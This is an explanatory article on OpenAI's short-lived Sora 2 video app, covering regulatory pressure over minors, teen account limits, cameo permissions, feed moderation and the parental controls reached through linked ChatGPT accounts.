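# Teen safety and parental controls in OpenAI's Sora 2 app

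## The Sora app and the pressure on OpenAI over minors

Sora was a social app for short AI-generated videos. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, launched it on 30 September 2025 and withdrew it on 26 April 2026. A video model called Sora 2 generated ten-second clips with sound from a user's text prompt or a photo with no people in it. Users could post clips to a feed, comment on other people's clips, send direct messages, or "remix" someone else's video by altering its prompt. The app was open to users aged 13 and over. OpenAI put extra limits on the accounts of users under 18 and let parents manage three settings through ChatGPT.

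Sora users had to film something only if they wanted to make a cameo. To do so, they followed on-screen instructions to record their face and voice once, which confirmed their identity and gave the model a likeness to work from. Sora 2 could then put them into any scene. Users decided who else could use their cameo and, according to Axios' *OpenAI's Sora app lets friends swap AI video cameos*, were notified when someone did and could delete the resulting video. OpenAI later renamed the feature "characters" and edited its old posts to match, so the word "cameo" no longer appears in its launch announcement, *Sora 2 is here* (2025).

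By default the feed leaned heavily towards people the user followed or dealt with, and towards videos likely to prompt the user to make one of their own. Users could also tell the ranking system in plain language what they wanted to see. OpenAI wrote that it was not optimizing for time spent in the feed, and named "doomscrolling, addiction, isolation, and RL-sloptimized feeds" as the concerns it had in mind. (RL is reinforcement learning, here a way of training a ranking system on what holds people's attention; "slop" is the usual insult for low-grade AI content.)

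At first the app was available only by invitation, on iPhones in the United States and Canada. Everyone who joined received invite codes to share with friends. OpenAI said it wanted people to join with people they knew.

### The first Sora was for adults

OpenAI released an earlier version of Sora in December 2024 as a website for making videos of up to 20 seconds, and offered it only to users aged 18 or older. The *Sora System Card* (2024), OpenAI's account of that model's risks and safeguards, lists the age limit along with a restriction on uploading faces and a stricter moderation threshold for prompts and uploads involving minors. OpenAI presented these measures as a cautious start that it would revisit as it learned how people used the tool.

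Testing supported this caution. Outside testers, who produced more than 15,000 generations between September and December 2024, found that a medical or fantasy setting in the prompt weakened the safeguards against sexual content until OpenAI added more. In the company's own evaluation, the finished system stopped about 97.6% of roughly 200 prohibited samples of nudity and suggestive material, and anything that got through went to an audience of adults.

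Less than ten months later, OpenAI relaxed two of those restrictions in one product. The Sora app admitted 13-year-olds and made the user's own face central to the experience. The company gave no reason in its launch post for lowering the minimum age. A flat rule had kept minors out of the first Sora. Because the new app admitted teenagers, OpenAI had to rely on filters, default limits and parental settings to protect them.

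### August and September 2025

OpenAI made this change while it was receiving its worst publicity yet over young users, all of it about ChatGPT.

On 26 August 2025, Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in San Francisco over the suicide of their 16-year-old son Adam, a California high school student who had talked to ChatGPT about killing himself. Their complaint, *Raine v. OpenAI* (2025), treats ChatGPT as a defective product. It includes claims of strict liability and negligence, each for faulty design and failure to warn. It also includes claims under California's unfair competition law and for wrongful death, and a survival action (a claim Adam could have brought had he lived).

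The family's central allegation, as Fortune (2025) reported it, was that OpenAI's systems detected how serious the conversations were but continued them because the company put engagement and session length ahead of the user's safety. The family also alleged that OpenAI already blocked users seeking copyrighted material but chose not to do the same for conversations about self-harm. This comparison strengthens a design-defect case because it suggests that the company had a working safeguard and did not use it. OpenAI offered its sympathies and said it was reviewing the filing. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025) noted that the company published a post the same day on safeguards it hoped to improve, including how ChatGPT blocks content and how easily users can reach emergency services.

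In late August, a bipartisan group of 44 state attorneys general wrote to OpenAI and other technology firms with "grave concerns" about children's conversations with chatbots. On 5 September, the attorneys general of California and Delaware, Rob Bonta and Kathleen Jennings, sent OpenAI a separate letter. Their letter carried more weight because both offices were then reviewing the company's bid to move to a for-profit model (MLex, *OpenAI warned over safety by California, Delaware AGs*, 2025). "The recent deaths are unacceptable," they wrote (WHYY, *Attorneys general warn OpenAI and other tech companies to improve chatbot safety*). They added that OpenAI's charitable mission obliged it to deploy AI safely and that their offices would enforce this obligation.

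The following week the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, ordered seven companies to hand over information about chatbots and minors. They included OpenAI, Meta, Snap and Character Technologies, which makes the companion service Character.AI. The agency asked how the firms made money from engagement, how they tested for harm before and after release, what they told parents, and how they enforced their own age limits (Federal Trade Commission, 2025). Several of those questions would also have suited a video app, but the agency asked them about chatbots acting as companions. It issued the orders under a power reserved for broad studies with no specific law enforcement purpose, and did not accuse any of the companies of wrongdoing.

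On 16 September a Senate Judiciary subcommittee held a hearing titled "Examining the Harm of AI Chatbots", at which parents testified about ChatGPT and Character.AI. Robbie Torney of Common Sense Media, a nonprofit that reviews media and technology for families, later answered senators' written questions. In *Questions for the Record*, Torney (2025) warned that the platforms' terms of service create significant legal uncertainty for independent safety testing. This concern is relevant to products like Sora, about which outsiders learned little. On the day of the hearing, Altman announced plans for teenagers on ChatGPT. Insurance Journal's *Parents Slam OpenAI, Character.AI Over Safety in Senate Hearing* (2025) describes two parts: software to estimate whether a user is under 18, and new controls for parents.

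It did not satisfy Senator Josh Hawley, a Republican, who two days later demanded documents from Altman about the risks ChatGPT poses to children and teenagers. "And your company's products are responsible," he wrote in a letter quoted in Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Probed Over Risks to Teen Safety After Senate Testimony* (2025).

### Two launches in two days

OpenAI released ChatGPT's parental controls on Monday 29 September and the Sora app the next day. Sora had its own parental settings, which parents reached through the same linked ChatGPT account. OpenAI announced these settings to parents in a paragraph added to the top of Monday's post. Age prediction, which Altman had also promised, was still months away.

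For ChatGPT, the link between pressure and product is documented. OpenAI wrote in *Introducing parental controls* (2025) that it had worked with Common Sense Media and policymakers, and it named the attorneys general of California and Delaware, who had written to the company three weeks earlier. Torney, quoted in the post, called the controls "a good starting point for parents".

The case is weaker for Sora. Its settings used a system that OpenAI had built for ChatGPT while under scrutiny, and the company would have had a hard time that week launching anything for teenagers without parental controls. The dates support that much, but they do not show that anyone had asked for these particular settings. The Raines, the attorneys general, the FTC and the senators were all worried about conversations in which a chatbot discussed suicide with a boy or posed as a friend, not about a video feed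 or a classmate making clips with a teenager's face.

It is also unclear when OpenAI designed the teen measures. The Sora team had been playing with what it called the "upload yourself" feature for several months before launch, so work on the app probably began before the Raines sued. OpenAI's launch post listed worries about doomscrolling and addiction, which come from a decade of argument about social media and have little to do with chatbots. A reasonable guess is that the September pressure influenced where OpenAI put the parental settings and how prominently it advertised them, but that some protection for teenagers would have existed anyway.

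However, two weeks after bereaved parents testified in the Senate, OpenAI opened its new social app, Sora, to 13-year-olds, though it had withheld Sora from minors the year before. The pressure may have made the company more careful about ChatGPT, but it did not stop the company from offering Sora to minors.

### Scrutiny after the launch

In October the attorneys general of California and Delaware attached conditions to OpenAI's restructuring, which gave them continuing influence over the company. The sharpest criticism of Sora itself came the next month from Public Citizen, a consumer advocacy group. In *Urgent Demand for the Immediate Withdrawal of Sora 2 Video Generation Model* (2025), a letter to Altman dated 10 November, the group asked OpenAI to take Sora 2 off every public platform. It sent copies to congressional oversight committees and the FTC.

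Most of the letter is about the use of people's likenesses and misinformation. Public Citizen objected to deepfakes of the actor Bryan Cranston and of dead celebrities, to fetish videos that users had made from women's cameos, and to watermarks that free online tools could remove in under four minutes. It cited a test by NewsGuard, a company that rates news sources, in which Sora 2 produced convincing news-style videos for 16 of 20 false claims. It also called the app's endless-scroll design addictive for users in general.

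Public Citizen's letter mentions minors in only one sub-point, which describes videos of young men, "potentially minors", with a porn star, and adults making content that depicted pre-teen girls. Both examples came from a single Business Insider article. They concern what people made with the app and tell us little about what teenagers saw on it. Public Citizen did not discuss the minimum age, the teen defaults or the parental settings. OpenAI had not replied when the Associated Press story on the letter, carried by Fortune (2025), went out the next day. Two other nonprofits, Ekō and Common Sense Media, looked more closely at what teenagers encountered on the app.

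No official inquiry naming both Sora and minors seems to have become public, at least in the United States. Officials focused on chatbots. In December 2025, a coalition of 42 attorneys general wrote to OpenAI, Google, Meta, Microsoft and others to demand better safeguards. The Pennsylvania Attorney General's announcement, *AG Sunday Leads Coalition of 42 Attorneys General* (2025), describes harmful interactions with bots.

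States sued OpenAI only after Sora had closed. Florida sued on 1 June 2026. The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) opens by referring to OpenAI's web page on ChatGPT's parental controls, followed by the words "Not so." Later that month, OpenAI promised to respond "constructively" to an inquiry by a group of states, Fortune (2026) reported. In August, it combined its existing protections and some new ones, including reminders to take a break, as ChatGPT for Teens, which ABC7 San Francisco's *OpenAI introduces 'ChatGPT for Teens' experience amid scrutiny over child safety* (2026) describes.

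Eight more states still sued OpenAI on 14 October. According to Bernard and Hendrix's *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (2026), the states mainly allege that OpenAI made unfounded claims of safety, many of them to parents. Their second charge is that it collected children's data without proper consent or adequate steps to find out who was a child. They also say the 12+ and 13+ age ratings that OpenAI claimed for its app were part of a façade of safety. Oregon followed on 17 November with a claim for $2.035 billion. According to the Oregon Department of Justice's *AG Rayfield Launches “Keeping Kids Safe” Initiative, Takes Action Against OpenAI* (2026), the claim is based on the dangers of ChatGPT to children and on what the company told parents about them. No court has yet tested these allegations, and the harms they describe are mainly those of a chatbot. They bear on Sora only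 indirectly, by challenging the same company's assurances to parents.

### Closure

Sora reached the top of the US App Store soon after its debut, but interest then fell. Engadget's *OpenAI is shutting down its Sora video generation app* (2026) cites figures from the analytics firm Appfigures showing that new downloads in December 2025 were 32% lower than in November, although most apps do well in December. On 24 March 2026, OpenAI announced that it would close the app.

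"As we focus and compute demand grows", an OpenAI spokesperson said in a short explanation of the shutdown, the Sora research team would continue working on world simulation (modeling how physical scenes behave) to advance robotics. Axios' *OpenAI to discontinue Sora video app* (2026) likewise reported that Sora was using significant computing power while all the leading AI companies were short of it. OpenAI was by then courting programmers and business customers. Disney withdrew from its agreement to bring its characters to Sora and from a planned $1 billion investment.

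OpenAI did not mention teen safety when it explained why it was closing Sora. Press coverage of the closure recalled complaints about the app, but Associated Press' *OpenAI pulls the plug on Sora* (2026), for instance, focused on nonconsensual images and deepfakes of public figures. Nothing in OpenAI's explanation suggests that it closed Sora because the protections for minors had failed, or that it thought they had worked.

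The app and website shut down on 26 April, just under seven months after launch. OpenAI's *What to know about the Sora discontinuation* gives 24 September 2026 as the end date for the API, which outside developers used to access the model.

The Raine case has outlasted the app. OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused Adam Raine's death and says the chatbot directed him to seek help more than 100 times, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025). In February 2026, a judge joined the suit with eleven others over Matthew Raine's opposition and paused them all until a trial judge took over, according to the Superior Court of California's *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026). No trial date appears to be public.

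## The limits built into teen accounts

OpenAI automatically applied most of Sora's teen protections to users it knew were teenagers. These users got a filtered feed, a limit on scrolling and some protection from adult strangers, even if their parents did not know about the app.

### Age

Users signed in to Sora with their ChatGPT account and verified their age, according to BGR's *You Can Use OpenAI's Sora 2 On Your iPhone Right Now*. Good Morning America reported that OpenAI's terms required a parent's permission for anyone under 18.

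Sora's age verification seems to have involved little more than asking users their age. Nelson (2025), in *What Is OpenAI's Sora?*, called it "entirely self-reported". Nelson was writing for BrightCanary, which sells software for monitoring what children type and so had a commercial reason to emphasize gaps, but OpenAI's own account is consistent with the claim. OpenAI's *Sora 2 System Card* (2025), published on launch day, promised stricter filtering for "users we believe may be under the age of 18" without explaining how the company formed that belief. It listed age prediction among the features OpenAI was still investing in. A 14-year-old who gave a false birth year at launch therefore probably got an adult account, with almost none of the protections described below.

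OpenAI introduced age prediction on ChatGPT on 20 January 2026, sixteen weeks after it launched Sora. According to OpenAI's *Our approach to age prediction* (2026), the software's inputs include how long the account has existed, the hours when its owner is active, patterns of use over time and the age the owner gave. When the company was unsure of a user's age, it applied the teen settings. An adult wrongly classed as a teenager could regain full access by sending a selfie to Persona, an identity-checking firm.

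It is unclear whether any of this reached Sora. Neither the January post nor OpenAI's help page *Age prediction in ChatGPT* mentions the app, though the help page is weaker evidence because OpenAI has updated it since Sora closed. The best evidence that it did reach Sora is OpenAI's *Strong Teen Safety Protections*, an undated one-page comparison of adult and teen accounts that lists age prediction in its first row and Sora's limits in its last. ChatGPT and Sora used the same account, so OpenAI could easily have carried a "probably under 18" label over to Sora. It may well have done so, but it does not appear to have confirmed this. Even if it did, age prediction would have covered only about the app's last three months.

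### Making a video

Sora ran safety filters before and after generating a video. Before generation, classifiers, programs trained to sort content into categories, checked the prompt and any uploaded image, and the app refused the request if they flagged it. If the prompt passed, Sora 2 made the clip, and a second round of filters checked frames from the video, a transcript of the speech and a written description of the scene. This round used classifiers for child sexual abuse material and a "safety-focused reasoning monitor", a model OpenAI had trained to reason about its content policies. It was meant to catch forbidden videos that resulted from harmless-sounding prompts, whether or not the user intended it.

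Adults went through the same two rounds, but OpenAI set stricter thresholds for users it believed were under 18 and limited their ability to make certain kinds of age-inappropriate content. A classifier typically scores how likely something is to break a rule, and the company running it chooses the score at which to block. A stricter threshold stops more harmful videos but also more harmless ones. OpenAI published neither the thresholds nor the list of categories, so readers can't tell from its documents which prompts would have worked for a 19-year-old and failed for a 16-year-old.

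If the classifiers detected a possible minor in an uploaded image or a cameo, every later video based on that material had to pass even stricter thresholds. This rule did not depend on anyone's stated age, so it should have applied to an adult who made a video with a 15-year-old's cameo, and to a 14-year-old who had signed up as a 25-year-old and then recorded their own face. It was one of the few protections that could still work when a user gave a false birth date. But it relied on guessing age from appearance, which is hard with a 17-year-old, and OpenAI did not say that detecting a young face changed anything else about the account. The 14-year-old would presumably have kept the adult settings for scrolling and messages.

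Before launch, outside testers tried to get around the filters, including the policies on youth safety and the use of likenesses, and OpenAI adjusted its blocklists and thresholds in response. OpenAI acknowledged that some violations might still get through, and in *Launching Sora responsibly* (2025) it admitted that perfect protections for audio are difficult. Ekō's *OpenAI’s Sora 2 exposes teens to violent, racist, and harmful content* (2025) describes videos of drug abuse and school shootings that researchers were still able to make on teen accounts.

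### What the feed showed

Teenagers had a personalized feed by default, even if they never made a video. OpenAI's *The Sora feed philosophy* (2026) lists the signals that could be used to rank posts in it. These included the user's posts, follows, likes, comments, remixes and rough location, such as their city. They also included the video's views, its author's follower count, how the author's earlier posts had done, and a safety signal for whether the post broke the rules. The system used these signals to predict what a user might like to see and "riff off of".

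The list also includes the user's ChatGPT history. Using it for teenagers is awkward, because the complaints against OpenAI in 2025 were about how much teenagers confided in ChatGPT. On this description, a girl's questions to the chatbot about losing weight could have affected which videos she saw. OpenAI wrote only that it "may consider" the history, and users could switch this off in Sora's data controls. But the company mentioned no exception for teen accounts, so a teenager had to find the switch, or a parent had to turn off personalization altogether.

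OpenAI's rules on what could appear in the feed were broad. Beyond graphic sex, violence and hate, they covered:

- disordered eating, and unhealthy dieting or exercise;
- criticism or comparison of people's appearance;
- bullying;
- dangerous challenges that minors were likely to copy;
- content that glorified depression;
- low-quality posts that existed mainly as engagement bait.

Several of these rules seem written with teenagers in mind. On ChatGPT, OpenAI reserved similar protections, such as those against risky viral challenges and extreme beauty standards, for accounts it thought belonged to minors. On Sora, it included them in the rules for everyone's feed.

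OpenAI enforced these limits partly after the fact. Automated tools scanned everything in the feed, and staff reviewed users' reports and looked for content the software had missed. OpenAI argued that too many restrictions would stifle creativity, so it put strict filters where it thought the risks were highest and otherwise relied on reports and takedowns. This approach is normal for a social network, but it means someone has to see a harmful video before it is taken down, and that person could be as young as 13.

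OpenAI's description of the feed changed over time. In September 2025, the company wrote that its classifiers aimed to keep the public feed in line with its under-18 policies for users of all ages, and its launch-day safety post described the feed as "designed to be appropriate for teens". In the updated version of that post, *Creating with Sora safely* (2026), dated 23 March, OpenAI describes the feed as appropriate "for all Sora users" and says it filters out harmful or age-inappropriate content for teen accounts. The same wording appears in the feed philosophy of 3 February and may be older, because the launch announcement already linked to a document of that name.

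OpenAI may have loosened the feed for adults and added a second filter for teenagers, or it may only have described more exactly what the app had always done. It announced no change, and the wording alone doesn't show which explanation is right. The difference would have mattered most to teenagers with adult accounts. A 14-year-old who had lied about their age would still have had a feed fit for teens if everyone got one, but not if the protection came from a filter on teen accounts.

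### How long a teenager could scroll

OpenAI also limited how much teenagers watched, but its three descriptions of the limit do not quite match. In its launch announcement, OpenAI described default limits on "how many generations teens can see per day in the feed". In its safety post from the same day, it described a limit on how much teens could scroll continuously. In its comparison of adult and teen accounts, it wrote that "infinite scroll is off by default".

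These limits could affect a teenager quite differently. A daily cap would at some point have ended the session until the next day. A limit on continuous scrolling would have interrupted the session, but the teenager could presumably have resumed afterward. Turning off infinite scroll sounds like the same kind of interruption, and it does not limit total daily use.

VentureBeat's *OpenAI debuts Sora 2 AI video generator app with sound and self-insertion* gives the most concrete account. It reports that for users under 18, the feed paused after a set number of videos and resumed only after a cooldown. This fits two of OpenAI's three descriptions. The third, a daily cap, was either a loose description of the same limit or a separate limit that the company stopped mentioning.

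None of these reports gives the number of videos or the length of the cooldown, and the value of the measure depends on both. If a viewer watched ten-second clips to the end, a pause after 30 of them would come at five minutes, and a pause after 200 at just over half an hour. A cooldown of only a few seconds would barely interrupt viewing. VentureBeat added that adults got only a nudge when they seemed to be scrolling passively for a long time. The pause for teenagers was mandatory unless a parent with a linked account removed it.

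### Cameos

The tightest controls on Sora applied to people's faces. Recording a cameo included audio challenges to guard against impersonation. OpenAI's *Characters*, which uses the feature's later name, lists four options for who could use a cameo: only me, people I approve, mutuals (people who follow each other) and everyone. Owners could change this setting at any time, and could add their own instructions, such as never to show them in violent or political videos.

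In the launch announcement, OpenAI promised "stricter permissions" on cameos for teens, and in the system card it mentioned limits on how others could use a teenager's likeness. It didn't explain the permissions or limits in either document. They could have been a more private default, which a 13-year-old who wanted to be popular could change, or a rule that blocked the "everyone" setting altogether.

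*Is Sora 2 safe for kids?*, a guide from Qustodio, another seller of parental-control software, gives "only me" and "people I approve" as the default settings for teen accounts. That is plausible and would fit OpenAI's phrase, but the guide cites no source, and OpenAI does not seem to have published the defaults. VentureBeat's report that parents could manage cameo permissions is more doubtful, because OpenAI's own lists of parental settings include no such control.

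Under the "people I approve" setting, anyone a teen approved could make any video of her until she withdrew her approval. If a 15-year-old approved a boy in her class, for example, he could write a prompt in which she burst into tears in the school cafeteria. Axios mentioned that users could also approve each use, but OpenAI described only choosing people beforehand and deleting videos afterwards.

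If the classifiers recognized her as a possible minor, his video had to pass the strictest thresholds. These filters work best on content that would be objectionable no matter who was in it. A video of a girl crying in a cafeteria breaks no obvious rule, and only people at her school would know why it was cruel. OpenAI acknowledged that some misuse depends on context, and said it used both automation and human review to find such cases. It also promised more human moderators to respond quickly to bullying.

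She might have turned on "Strict mode", an optional setting that limited embarrassing scenes and major changes to a person's appearance, but it is unclear whether this would have helped. OpenAI introduced Strict mode as a guard against "users you don't follow", then added that it worked "no matter who's using your character". If the first description was the accurate one, the setting would not have applied to a classmate she followed.

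Once the video existed, she could see it, even while it was still a draft in his account, and could delete or report it there. He could not download a draft that used her cameo. If he published the clip, it carried a watermark, and she could still delete it. She could also revoke his access to her cameo. OpenAI listed revoking access and removing videos as separate steps, so revoking probably stopped new videos and left the old ones for her to delete. By March 2026, blocking him would also have stopped him from using her cameo. In the launch version of the safety post, OpenAI had mentioned only that blocking hid her profile and stopped his messages.

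These protections worked only inside Sora, and only if she acted before he shared the clip elsewhere. Common Sense Media (2025) found OpenAI's measures against downloading other people's cameos easy to bypass, which could allow friends to share the videos anywhere. He could also have filmed the screen with a second phone, and deleting the video in Sora would not have removed his copy. OpenAI's internal search tools could trace a video back to Sora, which might have helped her prove to a school that the clip was fake, but they could not remove it from a group chat.

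### Photos of other people

For most of the app's life, the only approved way to put a private person into a video required that person's permission, because OpenAI blocked uploads of photos that showed realistic people. In its post of 23 March 2026, OpenAI dropped that rule and let users make videos from photos of family and friends if they attested that the people in them had consented and that they had the rights to the image.

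So a photo from a class trip and the boy's word would have been enough. The girl did not need a cameo or even a Sora account. To compensate, OpenAI set stricter rules for photo-based videos than for cameos, set even stricter ones for children and people who looked young, and watermarked every photo-based video that a user shared. The rules may have blocked a good deal. But in its post, OpenAI did not give people in photos the powers that cameo owners had to see drafts, delete videos or withdraw permission. The girl could report the clip if she came across it. OpenAI also did not say whether teen accounts could themselves upload photos of people.

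This was much weaker than the launch rules, which had required a live recording from the person in the video. OpenAI announced the next day that it was closing Sora.

### Contact with adults

OpenAI limited contact between teenagers and adults in two ways. Adults could not start a direct message conversation with a teen, and the app did not recommend teen profiles to adults.

The ban on adults starting conversations with teenagers did not rule out replies if the teenager wrote first. OpenAI also did not recommend teenagers' profiles to adults, but it did not say that it kept adults from finding a teenager by name or commenting on a teenager's public posts. It did run comments through its safety filters, and anyone could block or report an account. A parent with a linked account could also turn off the teenager's direct messages.

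Age was again the weak point. Nelson noted that adults could lie about their age to message teens, and age prediction might have made this problem worse. On ChatGPT, OpenAI applied teen settings when it was unsure of a user's age, which is the cautious choice when the danger is what the user might see. If it did the same on Sora, an adult whom the software mistook for a teenager would have got a stricter feed, but possibly also the ability to start conversations with 13-year-olds.

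## Parental controls through a linked ChatGPT account

Parents could change three settings on a teen account: the personalized feed, the limit on continuous scroll, and direct messages. OpenAI put these controls in ChatGPT rather than in Sora, so parents had to link their own ChatGPT account to the teenager's.

### Linking the accounts

A parent or a teenager could invite the other to link accounts. To invite a teenager, a parent opened the settings in ChatGPT, chose "Parental controls" and then "Add family member", and entered the teenager's email address or phone number. According to Make Tech Easier's *How to Set up Parental Controls in ChatGPT*, the teenager then opened a message from OpenAI, signed in and pressed "Accept". A parent invited by a teenager had to accept in the same way. ETCentric's *OpenAI Rolls Out New Parental Controls to Help Protect Kids* (2025) adds that the controls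 worked only on ChatGPT's website at first, with mobile versions to follow.

Once the accounts were linked, the parent could select the teenager's name in their own settings and change the teenager's settings. The teenager could see these settings but not change them. According to OpenAI's *Managing parental controls in ChatGPT*, a help page that the company was still updating in November 2026, a parent can link to several teenagers, but a teenager can link to only one parent at a time, so parents who live apart cannot both manage the settings at once.

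Either the parent or the teenager could unlink the accounts at any time without the other's agreement. If the teenager unlinked them, OpenAI notified the parent, who could no longer manage the settings. OpenAI did not explain what happened to Sora settings the parent had changed. On ChatGPT today, unlinking lifts a parent's block on the health feature. If Sora worked the same way, a teenager whose parent had turned off direct messages could restore them by unlinking the accounts.

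Linking may also have helped when a teenager had given a false age. In its September 2025 post, OpenAI called parental controls "the most effective way" for parents to make sure a teenager got the teen version of ChatGPT until age prediction was ready. OpenAI doesn't seem to have said whether this carried over to Sora. If it did, linking with a parent would have moved a 14-year-old who had signed up as an adult to a teen account with all the default limits, which would have mattered more than any of the three switches.

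### The three Sora settings

In an early version of its guide *ChatGPT parental controls*, the British online safety organization Internet Matters told parents to scroll to the bottom of the parental controls menu and click "Sora". This opened a separate panel with three Sora switches, labeled "Personalized feed", "Continuous feed" and "Messaging".

**Personalized feed.** Teenagers had a personalized feed by default, and a linked parent could switch them to a non-personalized one. OpenAI did not explain how it chose videos for the non-personalized feed, but it presumably at least stopped using the teenager's ChatGPT history. Because OpenAI personalized partly by the accounts a user followed, teenagers without personalization may have seen fewer clips from friends and more from strangers. The filter for teen accounts presumably applied to both feeds.

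Sora limited continuous scrolling for teenagers by default, whether or not a parent had linked an account. In its launch post, OpenAI promised that parents could "override infinite scroll limits". Turning on "Continuous feed" removed the interruptions, and turning it off restored them. The switch could therefore reduce a teenager's protection below the default but could not add to it.

Make Tech Easier nonetheless advised parents to turn the setting off, and Internet Matters also described it as something to disable. Both may have been giving general advice. If the setting was already on when a parent first opened the panel, however, linking alone would have lifted the limit, leaving teens slightly less protected unless their parents turned the setting off. This is probably not what happened, because OpenAI described the limit as a default for teens and did not mention that linking changed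 it.

The setting could also be abused, because none of the linking steps that OpenAI describes involves proof that the "parent" is a parent. A 15-year-old could have invited an older brother and asked him to remove the pauses.

Of the three settings, the one for direct messages added the most protection. Teenagers without a linked parent could use direct messages, but adults could not message them first. A linked parent could turn direct messages off entirely, which also stopped teenagers from writing to adults and classmates from bullying them by direct message. However, a parent could not allow messages with friends and block everyone else.

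### How the settings compared with ChatGPT's

Parents had more control over ChatGPT, even though they used the same linked account for both products.

| What a parent might want to control | ChatGPT, September 2025 | Sora |
|---|---|---|
| Hours of use | Could block access at set times ("quiet hours") | No setting |
| Sensitive content | Extra filter came on with linking; parent could turn it off | Teen filter on by default; no parental setting |
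| Use of past activity | Could turn off memory | Could turn off the personalized feed |
| Making images or videos | Could turn off image generation | No setting |
| Voice | Could turn off voice mode | No setting |
| Training of OpenAI's models | Could opt the teen out | No separate setting |
| Signs of self-harm | Alert after human review | No alert |
| Continuous scroll | No such feature | Could lift or restore the limit |
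| Direct messages | No such feature | Could turn them off |
| Who could use the teen's cameo | No such feature | No setting and no view |

ChatGPT's quiet hours almost certainly did not apply to Sora, though some parents may have assumed that the ChatGPT settings covered both apps. OpenAI defined quiet hours as times when ChatGPT can't be used, and Make Tech Easier found them in the ChatGPT panel, separate from the Sora switches. A parent who set quiet hours from 10 p.m. would therefore have blocked ChatGPT for the night but not Sora. To block Sora too, they would have needed the phone's own time limits.

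The scope of the image setting is slightly less clear because ETCentric linked it to the launch of Sora's parental controls. OpenAI's description mentions only creating and editing images in ChatGPT, and its list of Sora settings includes none for video creation. ETCentric probably combined two announcements. Parents could therefore block a teenager from making images in ChatGPT, but apparently could not block video creation in Sora.

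The model training switch is the only ChatGPT switch that may also have affected Sora. Make Tech Easier wrote that it controlled whether OpenAI could use a child's transcripts and files to train models for both products. It is unclear whether "files" included the videos a teenager made in Sora.

The teenager's parents also couldn't see who had permission to use her cameo, or what people had made with it, unless she handed over her phone. Common Sense Media listed this among the gaps in Sora's controls, along with the lack of alerts.

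The lack of alerts in Sora is harder to explain, since OpenAI had just built an alert system for ChatGPT. When software detected that a teenager might be thinking about self-harm, a small team of trained people reviewed the case. If they saw signs of acute distress, OpenAI contacted the linked parent by email, text message and phone notification, accepting that some alerts would be false alarms. Sora already checked every prompt for self-harm content, so OpenAI had at least part of what it needed to send similar alerts there. But going by its published descriptions, if a girl had asked Sora for a video of her own suicide, the app might have refused the prompt but OpenAI would not have told her parents, as it might have if she had written about the same thing to ChatGPT.

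OpenAI does not appear to have added any parental settings to Sora during the app's seven months. In March 2026, it still described the controls much as it had at launch.

### Should parents have to opt in?

OpenAI presented the controls as "optional and flexible", leaving each family to decide for itself. Parents disagree about how much a 17-year-old should scroll, and a setting that suits a child at 13 may be insulting at 17.

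The design also protected teenagers' privacy by letting parents control settings without seeing conversations on ChatGPT. OpenAI said it would share only what a parent needed to keep a teenager safe. A teenager who expects her parents to read everything has a reason to refuse the link or use another account. Some teenagers also have good reason to keep their conversations private from a parent. Ellen Fitzsimmons-Craft, a psychologist at Washington University in St. Louis, supports alerting parents about eating disorders but acknowledged in Engadget's *Child safety experts are skeptical of OpenAI's ChatGPT for Teens* that some parents are unhelpful or may be part of the problem.

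OpenAI apparently did not check who was a parent, so requiring the teenager to consent by pressing "Accept" also stopped a stranger or a controlling relative from taking over the teenager's settings.

However, the controls did nothing unless a parent knew about them, set them up and got the teenager to agree, and the teenager then kept the accounts linked. Many parents don't know that their child uses AI. In Pew Research Center's *What parents say about their teen’s AI use* (2026), about 51% of parents said their teenager used chatbots, while 64% of teenagers said they did. The survey was about chatbots, but there is little reason to think parents knew more about a new video app. Even people who review apps for a living could overlook the settings. The summary box in Protect Young Eyes' *Sora App Review* reads "No parental controls provided", although the review itself mentions a few. The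 box may refer only to controls inside the app, where most parents would have looked.

Parents who know about parental controls often don't use them. The Family Online Safety Institute found that families were more likely to have household rules than technical controls for every type of device it asked about. Josh Golin, who runs the children's advocacy group Fairplay, told Engadget that the overwhelming majority of parents don't use oversight tools, partly because companies deliberately make them hard to find.

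A determined teenager could also get around the link. Consumer Reports' *How to Use ChatGPT's Parental Controls* describes three ways to do this: opening a second ChatGPT account with another email address, using the chatbot without logging in, and writing prompts that get past its restrictions. Only the second account applies directly to Sora, which required users to sign in. Opening one would also have been more effective than unlinking the original account, because unlinking notified the parent and opening a new account presumably did not.

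Some critics object to the whole approach. Emily Cherkin, a Seattle parent who campaigns against heavy use of technology in schools, told Consumer Reports that the "illusion of control still puts the burden on parents". CHILD USA, a nonprofit that works on child protection law, asked whether voluntary dashboards reduce foreseeable risks or only create "the appearance of diligence".

These criticisms were aimed at ChatGPT, and they apply more strongly to it than to Sora. In September 2025, teenagers on ChatGPT got the extra content filter only after linking their account to a parent's. On Sora, the filter, the scroll limit and the ban on adults starting conversations came with the teen account, even without linking. Golin preferred protective defaults that parents could change, such as a built-in time limit. Sora's scroll limit worked in much the same way, which makes parents' power to lift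 it look more reasonable. But messages and the personalized feed were on unless a parent turned them off, and the critics have a strong case about these two settings.

The effect of these controls depended on how many families linked their accounts. OpenAI does not appear to have published the number of linked ChatGPT accounts or the number of parents who ever changed a Sora setting. The surveys suggest that uptake was low, but they can't show how low it was.

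### After Sora

Parents could still link accounts after the Sora app shut down. In July 2026, OpenAI began alerting linked parents when it banned a teenager's account for violent activity. It also let parents make Study Mode the default for new chats. In this mode, ChatGPT guides students with questions instead of simply answering. By November, the company's help page listed eleven settings, including switches for health data and ChatGPT's web browser, but none for Sora.

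OpenAI also reduced its reliance on linking accounts. On 18 August 2026, it launched ChatGPT for Teens, a version of the chatbot with stricter content rules and tools for schoolwork. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026) explains that users enter it automatically, without any action by a parent, if they give an age between 13 and 17 or if the company's software estimates that they are under 18. It covers free and paid personal accounts, according to MacRumors' *OpenAI Announces ChatGPT for Teens With Built-In Safeguards and Learning Prompts* (2026).

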